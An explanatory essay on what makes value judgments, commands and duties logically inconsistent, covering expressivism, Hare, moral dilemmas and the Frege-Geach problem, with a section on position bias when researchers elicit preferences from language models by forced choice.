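# Logical inconsistency in value judgments and the measurement of coherence in AI preferences

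## What makes claims inconsistent, and why value judgments are a hard case

Two claims are inconsistent when they cannot both be true. For example, "the Earth is older than four thousand years" and "the Earth is not older than four thousand years" are inconsistent, so anyone who believes both has made a mistake. This test works well for descriptive claims, which are true or false depending on how things are. It is harder to apply to value judgments, which rate something as good, bad, right, wrong, or better than something else. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgments describe anything. If "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude toward lying, much as a groan expresses pain, it is unclear how it could contradict "lying is not wrong", or how else the two could conflict.

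Philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s over what makes value judgments inconsistent. The question now also matters in practice, because researchers ask AI systems to choose between options and count how often the choices conflict. How much these conflicts matter depends partly on what standard of consistency, if any, applies to values.

### The ordinary test

According to the philosophers Baker and Woods in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency* (2015), three points about inconsistency ought to be common ground. Take any sentence *p* and its negation, not-*p*.

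1. *p* and not-*p* are inconsistent sentences.
2. *p* is true exactly when not-*p* is false, and false exactly when not-*p* is true.
3. A set of sentences is inconsistent exactly when its members cannot all be true together.

They mean these to hold for value sentences too. Their examples run from the wrongness of murder to the merits of Guns N' Roses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* lays out the standard model, on which a belief has a content (the thing believed) and two beliefs are inconsistent when their contents are. For example, someone who believes both that dogs howl and that they don't has inconsistent beliefs, because the two things she believes cannot both be true. Not all states of mind work this way. As Baker and Woods point out, someone can fear that a prisoner escaped and also fear that he did not, and there is nothing wrong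 with that. So someone who thinks value judgments are attitudes other than beliefs cannot simply assume that two value judgments are inconsistent whenever their contents are.

Even among descriptive claims, two claims that cannot both be true do not always contradict each other. "X is water" cannot be true together with "X is not water". It also cannot be true together with "X is not H2O", because water is H2O. Baker and Woods distinguish the two pairs by what a person has to know to see the clash. Understanding the word "not" is enough to see the first, while the second requires some chemistry.

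Logical inconsistency is inconsistency that depends on a privileged set of words, such as "not", "and" and "all". The dominant account, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, picks out those words and explains logical inconsistency by what follows from their meaning. Its main rival relies on rules of proof that apply to the form of sentences. On both accounts, logical inconsistency is primarily a property of sentences, because sentences have words and grammar. "X is water" and "X is not H2O" are metaphysically inconsistent, since they can't both be true given what water is, but their form allows the combination. A person who insists that a glass holds water and no H2O is wrong about chemistry but may not have made a logical error.

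### Cognitivism and expressivism

Cognitivism is the view that value judgments are beliefs and can be true or false in the ordinary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. For most cognitivists, this is like a dispute about the age of the Earth. Jane accepts a claim that Eric rejects, and they cannot both be right. A cognitivist need not think that any moral claims are true. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are beliefs but that all of them are false, because there are no moral facts. The standard cognitivist can explain inconsistency between value judgments exactly as she explains the case of the howling dogs.

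Expressivism is the view that value judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe facts. (It belongs to a slightly wider family of views called "non-cognitivism".) Ayer defended an early, blunt version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and that "wrongly" works like a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks. He accepted that someone who feels differently about stealing may quarrel with him but "cannot, strictly speaking, contradict me".

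Expressing an attitude is different from reporting one. "I disapprove of stealing" reports the speaker's attitude, so it is true if she disapproves and false if she doesn't. Booing expresses disapproval without making any claim. The difference matters because treating value judgments as reports of attitudes explains disagreement poorly. The philosopher Stevenson showed this in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) with a dialogue in which one person calls a thing good and another says it is not. If "good" means "desired by me", the exchange becomes "I desire this" and "That isn't so, for I don't". Both speakers can be telling the truth, so they have not contradicted each other.

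### The argument from motivation

One main reason for expressivism is the link between value judgments and action. Stevenson called this link the "magnetism" of goodness, meaning that a person who recognizes something as good thereby becomes more inclined to act in its favour. The argument also needs a second premise, usually credited to David Hume, that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a separate desire. If value judgments necessarily motivate, and beliefs on their own never do, then value judgments are not beliefs, or at least not only beliefs.

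Both premises have critics. The standard counterexample to the first is the amoralist, who sincerely accepts that lying is wrong but does not care. R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who treated moral judgments as a kind of prescription, replied that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to refer to what other people call wrong. Many cognitivists doubt that this fits every amoralist. On a weaker version of the premise, only rational people must be motivated by their own moral judgments. This is more plausible, but it gives expressivism less support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the judgment simply *is* an attitude, even an irrational person who makes the judgment should have the attitude. Hume's premise is also disputed. A cognitivist can also allow that moral words conventionally express attitudes while holding that they describe something as well. The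 argument makes a good case for a close tie between valuing and wanting, but it does not show that value judgments involve no belief.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The other main reason is that some moral disputes seem to persist even when both sides agree on the facts. Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. In disagreement in belief, one person believes something and another disbelieves it. In disagreement in attitude (in 1937 he wrote "interest"), one person favours something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. In his example, two people are planning an evening out, and one wants to go to the cinema while the other wants to go to the symphony. They disagree in a familiar sense, though neither has said anything the other thinks is false.

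Facts still matter in such a dispute. The cinema-goer mentions that Garbo is on at the Bijou, and her friend answers that Toscanini is conducting. Each hopes that new information will change what the other wants. Often it does, but Stevenson argued that it need not. He imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one arguing over whether a public dole would be good. They might discover and agree on every consequence of the dole and still give opposite verdicts.

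According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson's later work describes disagreement in belief as involving beliefs that cannot all be true, and disagreement in attitude as involving attitudes that no outcome could satisfy together. Most real moral arguments contain both. A union and a company negotiating wages may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, and also about whether wages should go up. Joint satisfaction is thus an early candidate for defining consistency among attitudes, as joint truth does among beliefs. Stevenson's account also improves on Ayer's, which committed him to saying that people never really dispute values, only facts, and that they resort to abuse when the facts run out.

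Philosophers have not settled how much moral disagreement would survive full information. Cognitivists attribute much of it to self-interest, prejudice, too little reflection, or disputes about non-moral facts. One of the better candidates for a disagreement that would survive comes from research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on a "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. The philosopher John Doris and others have argued, tentatively according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that ignorance of facts does not plausibly explain the difference from the North.

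Even if some disputes do survive, expressivism follows only if we also assume that, if wrongness were a fact, anyone who understood the word and knew all the other facts could not miss it. The water example gives some reason to doubt this, because people once used the word "water" competently without knowing that it named H2O.

### Truth in a minimal sense

Most expressivists now accept that value sentences can be true in a minimal sense. Few still agree with Ayer that they are neither true nor false. On the simplest version of the minimal view, to call a sentence true is just to assert it, so "it is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "lying is wrong". Anyone prepared to say the second can say the first, whatever she thinks value judgments are. An expressivist who holds this view can accept all three points listed earlier. She agrees that "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong"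 cannot both be true.

The dispute is then about whether truth or inconsistency comes first. Baker and Woods compare it to the puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. A realist (a cognitivist who thinks there are moral truths) starts from truth. The two sentences are inconsistent because they stand for propositions that cannot both be true. An expressivist starts from inconsistency. The sentences express attitudes that clash, so a speaker who uttered both would fail to communicate anything, and this inconsistency is why the sentences cannot both be true.

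Realists need to explain what propositions are and how we come to know about them, while expressivists need to explain what makes two attitudes clash without saying that the attitudes cannot both be true. Explaining the clash has proved hard even for the simplest pair of judgments, that something is wrong and that it is not wrong.

Some philosophers suspect that a minimal account of truth erases the difference between expressivism and cognitivism. If truth is minimal, perhaps belief is too, and a moral belief is just whatever state of mind a true-or-false moral sentence expresses. Expressivists would then agree with cognitivists that value judgments are true-or-false beliefs. James Dreier's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is that the two views still differ in their order of explanation. This seems the best reply available, but it means that expressivists who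 call value judgments true cannot use that truth to explain why values conflict.

### Three cases

Among value judgments, the pair "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" comes closest to a plain contradiction. Cognitivists count it as one, and so do expressivists who accept minimal truth, though the expressivists still have to explain why. Only someone with a view as austere as Ayer's would deny it, and this counts against the view, since the pair looks like a contradiction to nearly everyone.

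The next case is a preference cycle. A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. Suppose someone prefers a holiday on the coast to one in the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. None of these preferences is the negation of another, so they don't contradict each other on the surface. If each preference is read as a belief that one holiday is better than the other, the three beliefs can't all be true, provided that "better" means better in the same respect each time. Baker and Woods think this reading is bad psychology. Pizza is better than ice cream in one way and worse in another, and people's preferences do not track a single measure of value. Even if the reading were right, the conflict would depend on the meaning of "better", which is not usually counted as a logical word.

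They still regard the cycle as a real fault, in which attitudes clash even though their contents do not contradict one another. It is unclear what the traveller wants most, and she may spend effort and money swapping the coast for the city, the city for the mountains, and the mountains for the coast again. Whether this fault is less serious than a contradiction or just different from one depends on what preferences are for and which conditions they ought to meet.

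The third case comes from AI research. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. To elicit a preference, researchers describe two options and require the model to name one, which is called forced choice. Suppose a model picks A when A comes first in the question and B when B comes first.

Reversals like this are common enough that experimenters plan for them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks in randomized order and found that several had a large position bias, meaning they tended to pick an option because of where it appeared. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked about each pair ten times in each order and pooled the twenty answers. Pooling stops position from favouring either option, but it also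 gives a model that always names the first option the same score as a model that is evenly split between A and B, which is ten wins out of twenty for A.

When a model's answer changes with the order of the options, whether it has contradicted itself depends on the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used the same forced-choice format for factual comparisons, such as populations and half-lives, and for more subjective ones. If a model names one town as more populous in one order and the other town in the reverse order, the two answers contradict each other and at least one is false. The subjective questions have no agreed fact that would make either answer false. A model that is indifferent between two jokes can reasonably pick the first, just as a shopper can take the nearer of two identical tins. Indifference is a weaker excuse when more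 is at stake, as in the data set that asks which person to sacrifice, where a position bias makes the model's choice of who dies depend on the order of the options.

The model may also have no preference to call inconsistent. Ajayi and colleagues note that some people think language models only generate text and have no underlying values, in which case the reversal is a by-product of how the question was asked. Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by counting any disposition to choose one thing over another as a preference. By that definition, a model that always takes the first option is consistent, because it prefers whichever option comes first and has no preference between A and B themselves.

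## Whether commands and duties can contradict one another

Commands are a good test of the idea that attitudes are consistent when something could satisfy them all, because nobody thinks that "Shut the door" is true or false. Yet an officer who orders a soldier both to shut a door and to leave it open has made some kind of mistake. In *Problems of the Self*, the philosopher Bernard Williams states the obvious proposal that two commands are inconsistent exactly when it is logically impossible to obey both. Obedience then plays the role for commands that truth plays for descriptive claims. If this works for commands, it may also work for duties, and so for value judgments that tell people what to do.

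Obedience and truth are only partly alike. Williams, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, says that we change statements to fit the world but change the world to fit commands. If someone says that an open door is shut, the mistake is in the statement, but if he ignores an order to shut it, any mistake is in what he did.

### Jørgensen's dilemma

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen (1937), in *Imperatives and logic*, counted requests, pleas and wishes as imperatives along with orders, so "Multiply 3 by 5" and "Don't be silly" both qualify. His puzzle, which Karpov (2013), in *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma*, quotes in full, is that logical inference normally involves only sentences that can be true or false. Imperatives cannot be either. Yet some inferences among them look perfectly good:

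- Keep your promises.
- This is one of your promises.
- So, keep this promise.

The logician Alf Ross named the puzzle after Jørgensen in 1944. Both men tried to solve it, but Sievers (2016) says neither succeeded. One possible solution is to deny that the example is an inference. Another is to base logic on a property other than truth, and obedience is the natural candidate.

### Hare's division of the sentence

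R. M. Hare took the second approach in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He rewrote "You are going to shut the door" as "Your shutting the door in the immediate future, yes" and "Shut the door" as "Your shutting the door in the immediate future, please". Hare called the shared part, which represents a state of affairs, the phrastic. He called the "yes" or "please" the neustic, which marks what the speaker does with the phrastic, such as asserting or commanding it.

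Hare thought that logical relations hold between phrastics. In a passage quoted in *Inferential Validity and Imperative Inference Rules* (1969), he suggests rebuilding the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" out of phrastics alone and then adding the neustics. "Shut the door" and "Do not shut the door" therefore conflict because their phrastics contradict each other, just as "You will shut the door" and "You will not shut the door" do.

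Hare also tied value judgments to commands. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had treated "Killing is evil" as another way of saying "Do not kill". Hare made a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that for him "You ought to shut the door" entails "Shut the door". Anyone who says that you both ought and ought not to shut it is therefore committed to two commands that nobody could obey together.

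But contradictory contents don't always make a fault, as Baker and Woods's example of the two fears about a prisoner shows. Hare needs a reason why commanding is different from fearing. The philosopher Peter Geach gave one in a reply to Williams: "we wish the commands we give to be obeyed". Someone who commands a contradiction is therefore bound to be disappointed. This seems right for orders but is less clear for advice because, as Williams points out, an adviser may be content to leave the decision to the person she advises.

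Inference between commands raises more problems than inconsistency between them. Suppose one command entails another whenever nobody could obey the first without obeying the second. Then "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it". Williams objected that the conclusion allows a choice that the premise does not, so a speaker who moves from one to the other has changed his mind. Hare replied that hearers normally take "or" to imply permission to do either, but that the original order cancels this implication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example from the philosopher Bob Hale. "Light the fuse and step back three paces" would entail "Light the fuse", which is not something to tell a person who is likely to forget the rest. Inferences that also rely on facts are even more problematic. Someone who intends to get drunk, and knows that drinkers get hangovers, does not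 thereby intend to have a hangover.

Williams concluded that there is generally no inference among commands. But he never denied that commands can be inconsistent, and he and Hare use nearly the same test for inconsistency. So the part of Jørgensen's puzzle about conflict has a fairly good answer, however the part about inference is resolved.

### Two promises and an accident

Duties are a harder case, because a decent person can have duties that she cannot carry out together. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) describes Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten. She has time for both, but if an accident closes the only road between the two places, she can keep either promise but not both.

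It matters that Mary made both promises in good faith. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets aside people who knowingly make incompatible promises. Their own wrongdoing created the conflict, so it gives us little reason to think that morality itself is incoherent.

The story does not contain a contradiction by itself. "Mary ought to go to the gym" contradicts "It is not the case that Mary ought to go to the gym", but neither the other promise nor the closed road implies the second statement. Deriving a contradiction takes two general principles. O stands for "Mary ought to bring it about that", G for "she meets the friend at the gym", and A for "she meets the friend at the airport".

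1. O(G), because she promised.
2. O(A), because she promised.
3. She cannot do both G and A.
4. If O(G) and O(A), then O(G and A). This applies the agglomeration principle, on which anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
5. If O(G and A), then she can do both G and A. This applies the principle that "ought" implies "can".
6. O(G and A), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. It is not the case that O(G and A), from 3 and 5.

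Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so we must reject at least one line above them. McConnell denies that lines 1 to 3 are ever all true when "ought" means what a person ought to do, all things considered. On his view, one duty overrides the other, even if nobody can tell which. For evenly matched duties, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a related reply, on which Mary's only real duty is to keep one promise or the other. Few people think someone who can save only one of two drowning swimmers does wrong whichever she saves. Other philosophers, including E. J. Lemmon, rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can", while Williams rejected agglomeration.

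### Why Williams compared duties to desires

Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that a person aware of such a conflict thinks that she ought to do each of the two things, but not that she ought to do both together. The same distinction applies to what she can do, since Mary can get to the gym and can get to the airport but cannot get to both.

He also compared conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief and of desire. Suppose a man believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964, and also that she is a Conservative. The beliefs are logically consistent, but no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. When he learns this, at least one of his beliefs will tend to weaken, because believing something is believing it to be true. Now suppose a man wants a drink and also wants to stay in his comfortable seat, but can't reach the drinks from there.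 Discovering this does not weaken either desire. In both examples "it is the world, not logic" that makes the two beliefs or desires incompatible, but only the believer has learned that he was wrong about something.

Williams thought that duties are more like desires than beliefs. If Mary drives to the airport, she may still feel bad about the friend waiting at the gym. That feeling makes more sense if she still has a duty to him after the accident than if the closed road had shown the duty to be void, as a fact can show a belief to be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rationality requires us to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but doesn't require us to think the same of ethical conflicts.

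McConnell answers that regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost, even when the person did what she should have done. Remorse would imply wrongdoing, but insisting that Mary ought to feel remorse assumes that she did wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who treats her regret as proof that the unmet duty still applied. It is a weaker objection to the comparison itself, because the closed road gives Mary no reason to doubt that she made both promises or that promises matter.

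Giving up agglomeration blocks some reasonable conclusions. Before the accident, it was natural to conclude that Mary ought to meet both friends, which depends on agglomeration. Beirlaen also discusses Smith, who ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, but ought not to fight because he is a pacifist. Clearly he ought to perform alternative service, but standard logics of duty cannot derive this without combining the two duties. Beirlaen proposes combining duties only when the person can fulfil both. This gives the right result for Smith, and for Mary before and after the accident.

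Even so, another derivation reaches a contradiction without agglomeration. It assumes that no action is both obligatory and forbidden, and that if Mary ought to do one thing, she also ought to do whatever doing it makes unavoidable. After the accident, she can't meet the friend at the gym without missing the friend at the airport. So she ought to miss the friend at the airport, which is also forbidden because she ought to meet that friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these assumptions as harder to deny than the ones in the first derivation, and this seems correct. Defenders of dilemmas usually deny that a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it makes unavoidable. The hangover example gives them some support, since Mary's promise to one friend need not create a duty to disappoint the other, just as a drinker need not intend the hangover.

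### Marcus on consistent rules

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas do not show that moral rules are inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable" in every circumstance that arises there. (A possible world is a complete way that things could have been.) The rule "Keep your promises" is consistent by this definition, because there could have been a world in which no accident ever prevented people from keeping their promises. A set of rules is inconsistent only if people could not follow all of them in any possible world. Williams mentions a man who thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports as such and also ought to go foxhunting as such. He could not do both in any possible world, because foxhunting is a blood sport.

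Marcus defines consistency for rules much as logicians define it for descriptive sentences. The two beliefs about the minister are also consistent, even though, given the facts, they can't both be true. Marcus is right that Mary's predicament does not make the rule about promises contradictory.

But this test is easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two requirements are consistent because a lawyer could meet both if no client ever lied, but that does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. A code could produce conflicts every day and still be consistent in Marcus's sense. People want a moral code to guide them in the actual world, and this kind of consistency does not ensure that it will.

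It is also unclear how much the distinction between logical and factual clashes matters. *On essentially conflicting desires* argues that a person's desires are inconsistent when she cannot fulfil them all, whatever their logical form. It also argues that desires which conflict by nature are common and no worse for her than desires which conflict by accident. If duties resemble desires as closely as Williams thought, Marcus's test can identify which codes are contradictory without identifying which are worst to live by.

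### Permissions, comparisons and embedded sentences

Joint satisfaction works best for commands and duties, which require someone to do something, as permissions do not. Hare suggested that a command and a permission are inconsistent when nobody could act on both. On that test, "Post the letter" is inconsistent with "You may refrain from posting the letter". Williams noticed that the same test would make "You may post the letter" inconsistent with "You may refrain from posting it", since nobody can act on both. Every action would then be either obligatory or forbidden. If we say instead that a permission requires nothing and is satisfied whatever the hearer does, "Post the letter, but I permit you not to" passes the test, because the hearer can satisfy both parts by posting the letter. Yet Williams seems right that this remark is paradoxical.

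Comparisons raise a different problem. The traveller whose preferences among the coast, the mountains and the city form a cycle can act on every one of them if a travel agent offers her two holidays at a time. She fails only when all three are available together, because whichever she picks, she prefers another. An AI model answering forced-choice questions could likewise act on a cyclic set of preferences in every answer. To say what is wrong with the cycle, we need conditions on how preferences fit together across different choices.

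Value words also appear in sentences that command nothing. A person can accept "If lying is wrong, the advertisement should come down" while thinking nothing is wrong with lying. Geach based a well-known argument against expressivism on such sentences. Hare later divided his neustic in two, as Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 2* describes. The "tropic" marks a sentence's mood, and the neustic now marks only the speaker's assent. A teacher who uses "The cat is on the mat" as an example withholds that assent. This division helps explain how someone can utter a sentence in the imperative mood without commanding anything, but it does not explain what a person commits herself to by accepting the whole "if" sentence.

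On Hare's view, "Lying is wrong" entails the command "Do not lie", where "not" belongs to the phrastic, the part of the sentence that describes what is commanded. In "Lying is not wrong", "not" applies to "wrong". Someone who says this is not telling anyone to lie or to refrain from lying. At most she permits lying, so there is no second command for "Do not lie" to conflict with.

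## The difficulty of explaining why "wrong" contradicts "not wrong"

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, directed his argument about "if" sentences at the theory that calling an act bad condemns it and does not describe it. He asked how that theory could handle the following reasoning:

- If doing something is bad, then getting your little brother to do it is bad.
- Tormenting the cat is bad.
- So, getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

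The argument is valid, and Geach thought its validity depends on "bad" meaning the same thing throughout. The speaker, whom Geach imagines as a father, condemns tormenting the cat in the second premise but condemns nothing in the first, where nobody would take him to be condemning "doing something". A person could accept the first premise without disapproving of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who approves of tormenting cats could still accept the version of the premise about tormenting the cat.

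So if "bad" gets its meaning from being used to condemn things, it seems to change meaning between the premises, which would make the argument invalid. *The Frege Geach Problem* compares the argument to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because Barclays is a bank and banks are the shores of bodies of water.

Geach used the same argument against theories outside ethics. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin held that a person who says "I know Smith's Vermeer is a forgery" gives her hearers a guarantee rather than describing herself. But she gives no guarantee when she says "If I know Smith's Vermeer is a forgery, then ...", and the two sentences can still appear together in a valid argument. Geach credited the point to the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Philosophers therefore call this the Frege-Geach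 problem, although John Searle independently raised much the same objection in 1962.

### What an answer must supply

Hare's reply to Searle in 1970 set the terms for most later work. Mark Schroeder explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008) that Hare pointed out that "This is not green" is true under different conditions from "This is green", yet nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. "Green" contributes the same thing to both sentences, and "not" changes the truth conditions. Likewise, "Lying is not wrong" can express a different attitude from "Lying is wrong" without "wrong" changing its meaning, as long as a rule leads from one attitude to the other.

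It also has to be the right rule. Schroeder observes that a rule could turn every sentence containing "not" into a promise to get married before July, and this would explain nothing about "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good account should do the following:

- It should build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, because people easily understand moral sentences that they have never heard before.
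- It should preserve and explain logical relations, such as the validity of the argument about the cat.
- It should attribute plausible attitudes to speakers. For example, someone who says "I wonder whether lying is wrong" need not disapprove of lying.

Geach thought that expressivists would find it especially hard to explain the logic of moral sentences while attributing plausible attitudes to speakers. Cognitivists can do both easily, because "Lying is wrong" has the same content whether a speaker asserts it, wonders about it or puts it after "if", and the logic depends on that content.

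### Blackburn's approval of attitudes

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn made one of the first detailed attempts at an answer in *Spreading the Word* (1984). He proposed that an "if" sentence, or conditional, expresses an attitude toward other attitudes. On his account, someone who says "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting your little brother to lie.

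Schroeder (2011), in *higher-order attitudes, frege's abyss, and the truth in propositions*, sets out Blackburn's notation. "B!" is short for "boo" and "H!" for "hooray". Vertical bars around an attitude make a name for it, so that a person can boo or hooray the attitude itself. A semicolon shows that one attitude goes with another. The conditional then becomes:

H!( |B!(lying)| ; |B!(getting your little brother to lie)| )

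Suppose someone accepts this conditional and disapproves of lying, but does not disapprove of getting her brother to lie. She approves of a pattern of attitudes that she does not have. Blackburn says she has "a fractured sensibility which cannot itself be an object of approval".

Schroeder thinks the idea works better in negative form. A person can cheer for two opposite combinations of attitudes, so lacking one that she cheers for may not trouble her. He therefore suggests that the conditional expresses disapproval of a combination, namely disapproving of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie. Anyone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion then disapproves of her own state of mind.

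This proposal has two strengths. It identifies the attitude that a conditional expresses from the attitudes that its two halves express, and a person with nothing against lying can have that attitude. However, the proposal has a problem with its logic.

Disapproving of your own state of mind is uncomfortable, but it does not look like a contradiction. Someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong and orders a steak has a moral or practical failing, but her beliefs can be consistent. Bob Hale, G. F. Schueler, Nick Zangwill and Mark van Roojen all objected that Blackburn had explained this sort of failing rather than a failure of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* compares the failing to saying "It is raining but I don't believe that it is", which nobody can sensibly assert even though both halves could be true.

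Van Roojen made the objection more precise in 1996 by comparing two arguments, which Schroeder presents as follows.

| Argument with "if" | Argument about attitudes |
|---|---|
| Stealing is wrong. | Stealing is wrong. |
| If stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong. | It is wrong to disapprove of stealing and not disapprove of murder. |
| So, murder is wrong. | So, murder is wrong. |

The argument with "if" is valid, but the argument about attitudes is not. Disapproving of stealing but not of murder might be wrong because it alarms the neighbours, and that would not make murder wrong. Yet on Blackburn's account, at least in its negative form, the middle sentences of the two arguments express the same attitude, so if the account makes one argument valid, it makes both valid.

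An obvious repair is to say that "if" expresses some special attitude that "wrong" does not. Schroeder replies that a language could still have a word for calling things the object of that special attitude, and the unwanted arguments would arise again in that language. In 2008 he thought this reply was decisive against Blackburn's approach, but by 2011 he doubted that the problem was fatal. This is still the more serious of the two objections. An expressivist can dispute whether a failing counts as logical or merely practical, perhaps by saying that logical failings are one kind of practical failing, but would find it much harder to dispute that the argument about attitudes is invalid.

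### Three places for "not"

Since the mid-1990s, philosophers have worked less on "if" and more on "not". To show that the argument about the cat is valid, an expressivist must at least show that its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion, so she needs an account of "not". Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, calls it "a major embarrassment" that no expressivist had explained why "Murdering is wrong" is inconsistent with "Murdering is not wrong". This looks like the easiest inconsistency between value sentences to explain.

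Nicholas Unwin identified the difficulty in *Quasi-realism, negation and the Frege-Geach problem* (1999). There are three ways to negate a report of what someone thinks is right or wrong, but only two ways to negate the attitude report that expressivists replace it with. Schroeder illustrates this with a man called Jon.

| Jon's view | Expressivist translation |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of murdering. |
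| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of murdering. |
| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not murdering. |

If Jon merely does not think that murdering is wrong, he may never have considered the question. If he thinks that murdering is not wrong, he has considered it and decided that murder is permissible. If he thinks that not murdering is wrong, he believes that murder is a duty. In "Jon disapproves of murdering", a "not" can go in only two places, before "disapproves" and before "murdering". This leaves no translation for the view that murder is permissible, which "Murdering is not wrong" expresses.

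Schroeder proves that this view cannot be disapproval of something else, even something we have not yet thought of, provided that disapprovals conflict when their objects do. His proof works for any action, such as whistling.

1. Suppose "Whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some thing X. To conflict with disapproval of whistling, X must be incompatible with whistling.
2. Suppose "Not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some thing Y. By the same reasoning, Y must be incompatible with not whistling.
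3. X therefore requires not whistling and Y requires whistling, so X and Y are incompatible with each other.
4. It follows that "Whistling is not wrong" and "Not whistling is not wrong" are inconsistent.

But those two sentences are obviously consistent, because most people think that whistling is optional. So "not wrong" does not express disapproval of anything.

The natural way to fill the gap in the table is to introduce another attitude and say that Jon *tolerates* murdering, but this does not explain why tolerating something conflicts with disapproving of it. Schroeder imagines a woman who says that permissibility and impermissibility are two separate properties, neither of which she can analyse. She adds that "not permissible" is just her way of saying "impermissible", and that it is logically impossible for anything to have both properties. She could not explain this impossibility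 by appealing to the meaning of "not", because on her view "not permissible" does not contain the ordinary "not". An expressivist who takes disapproval and tolerance as basic has the same problem.

According to Mabrito (2018), in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons try to clarify tolerance by distinguishing a person who is merely not opposed to stealing from one who is *unopposed* to it. Being unopposed is an attitude in its own right, just as being unpleasant is more than failing to be pleasant. Nobody can be both opposed and unopposed to the same thing.

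This does give Jon a distinct state of mind. But Mabrito argues that two states can exclude each other without conflicting in the way that contradictory beliefs do. Nobody can both have a headache and not have one, but if Marie has a headache and Angela does not, they are not disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons have shown that a person cannot be both opposed and unopposed to stealing, but they still need to show that an opposed person and an unopposed person disagree. Mabrito's objection seems right, and it applies to any account that establishes only that disapproval and tolerance cannot occur together.

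The problem gets worse with more complex sentences. Thinking that murdering is wrong and stealing is wrong is different from thinking that it is wrong to do both. Schroeder argues that it is also different from simply having two disapprovals, because people do not believe the conjunction of everything they believe. So "and" apparently requires a new attitude, the negation of an "and" sentence requires another, and so on without end. Horgan and Timmons accept this and assign a new kind of attitude to every new kind of complex sentence. By contrast, descriptive sentences of any complexity need only one attitude, belief.

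### Two kinds of conflict

Schroeder's diagnosis begins with belief and intention. It is a mistake to believe both that the shop is open and that it is not, or to intend both to go to the shop and not to go. In each case, a person has the same attitude toward contradictory contents, and Schroeder calls this A-type inconsistency. He calls an attitude inconsistency-transmitting if having it toward inconsistent contents is itself inconsistent. Belief is inconsistency-transmitting, but wondering is not, since a person can wonder both whether the shop is open and whether it is closed without making a mistake.

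B-type conflict arises between different attitudes toward the same content, such as disapproving of murdering and tolerating it. Schroeder thinks good examples are rare. He mentions believing something while doubting it, and intending to do something while believing you won't, though he suspects these may be A-type conflicts. Even if a few B-type conflicts have no further explanation, an expressivist who needs a new attitude for every complex sentence needs infinitely many such conflicts.

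Intention matters to expressivists because it is their best example of an attitude other than belief that transmits inconsistency. Some philosophers argue that intentions conflict only because intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. If they are right, the conflict is really between beliefs, and expressivists lose their best example. Schroeder finds the arguments against this view powerful but leaves the question open.

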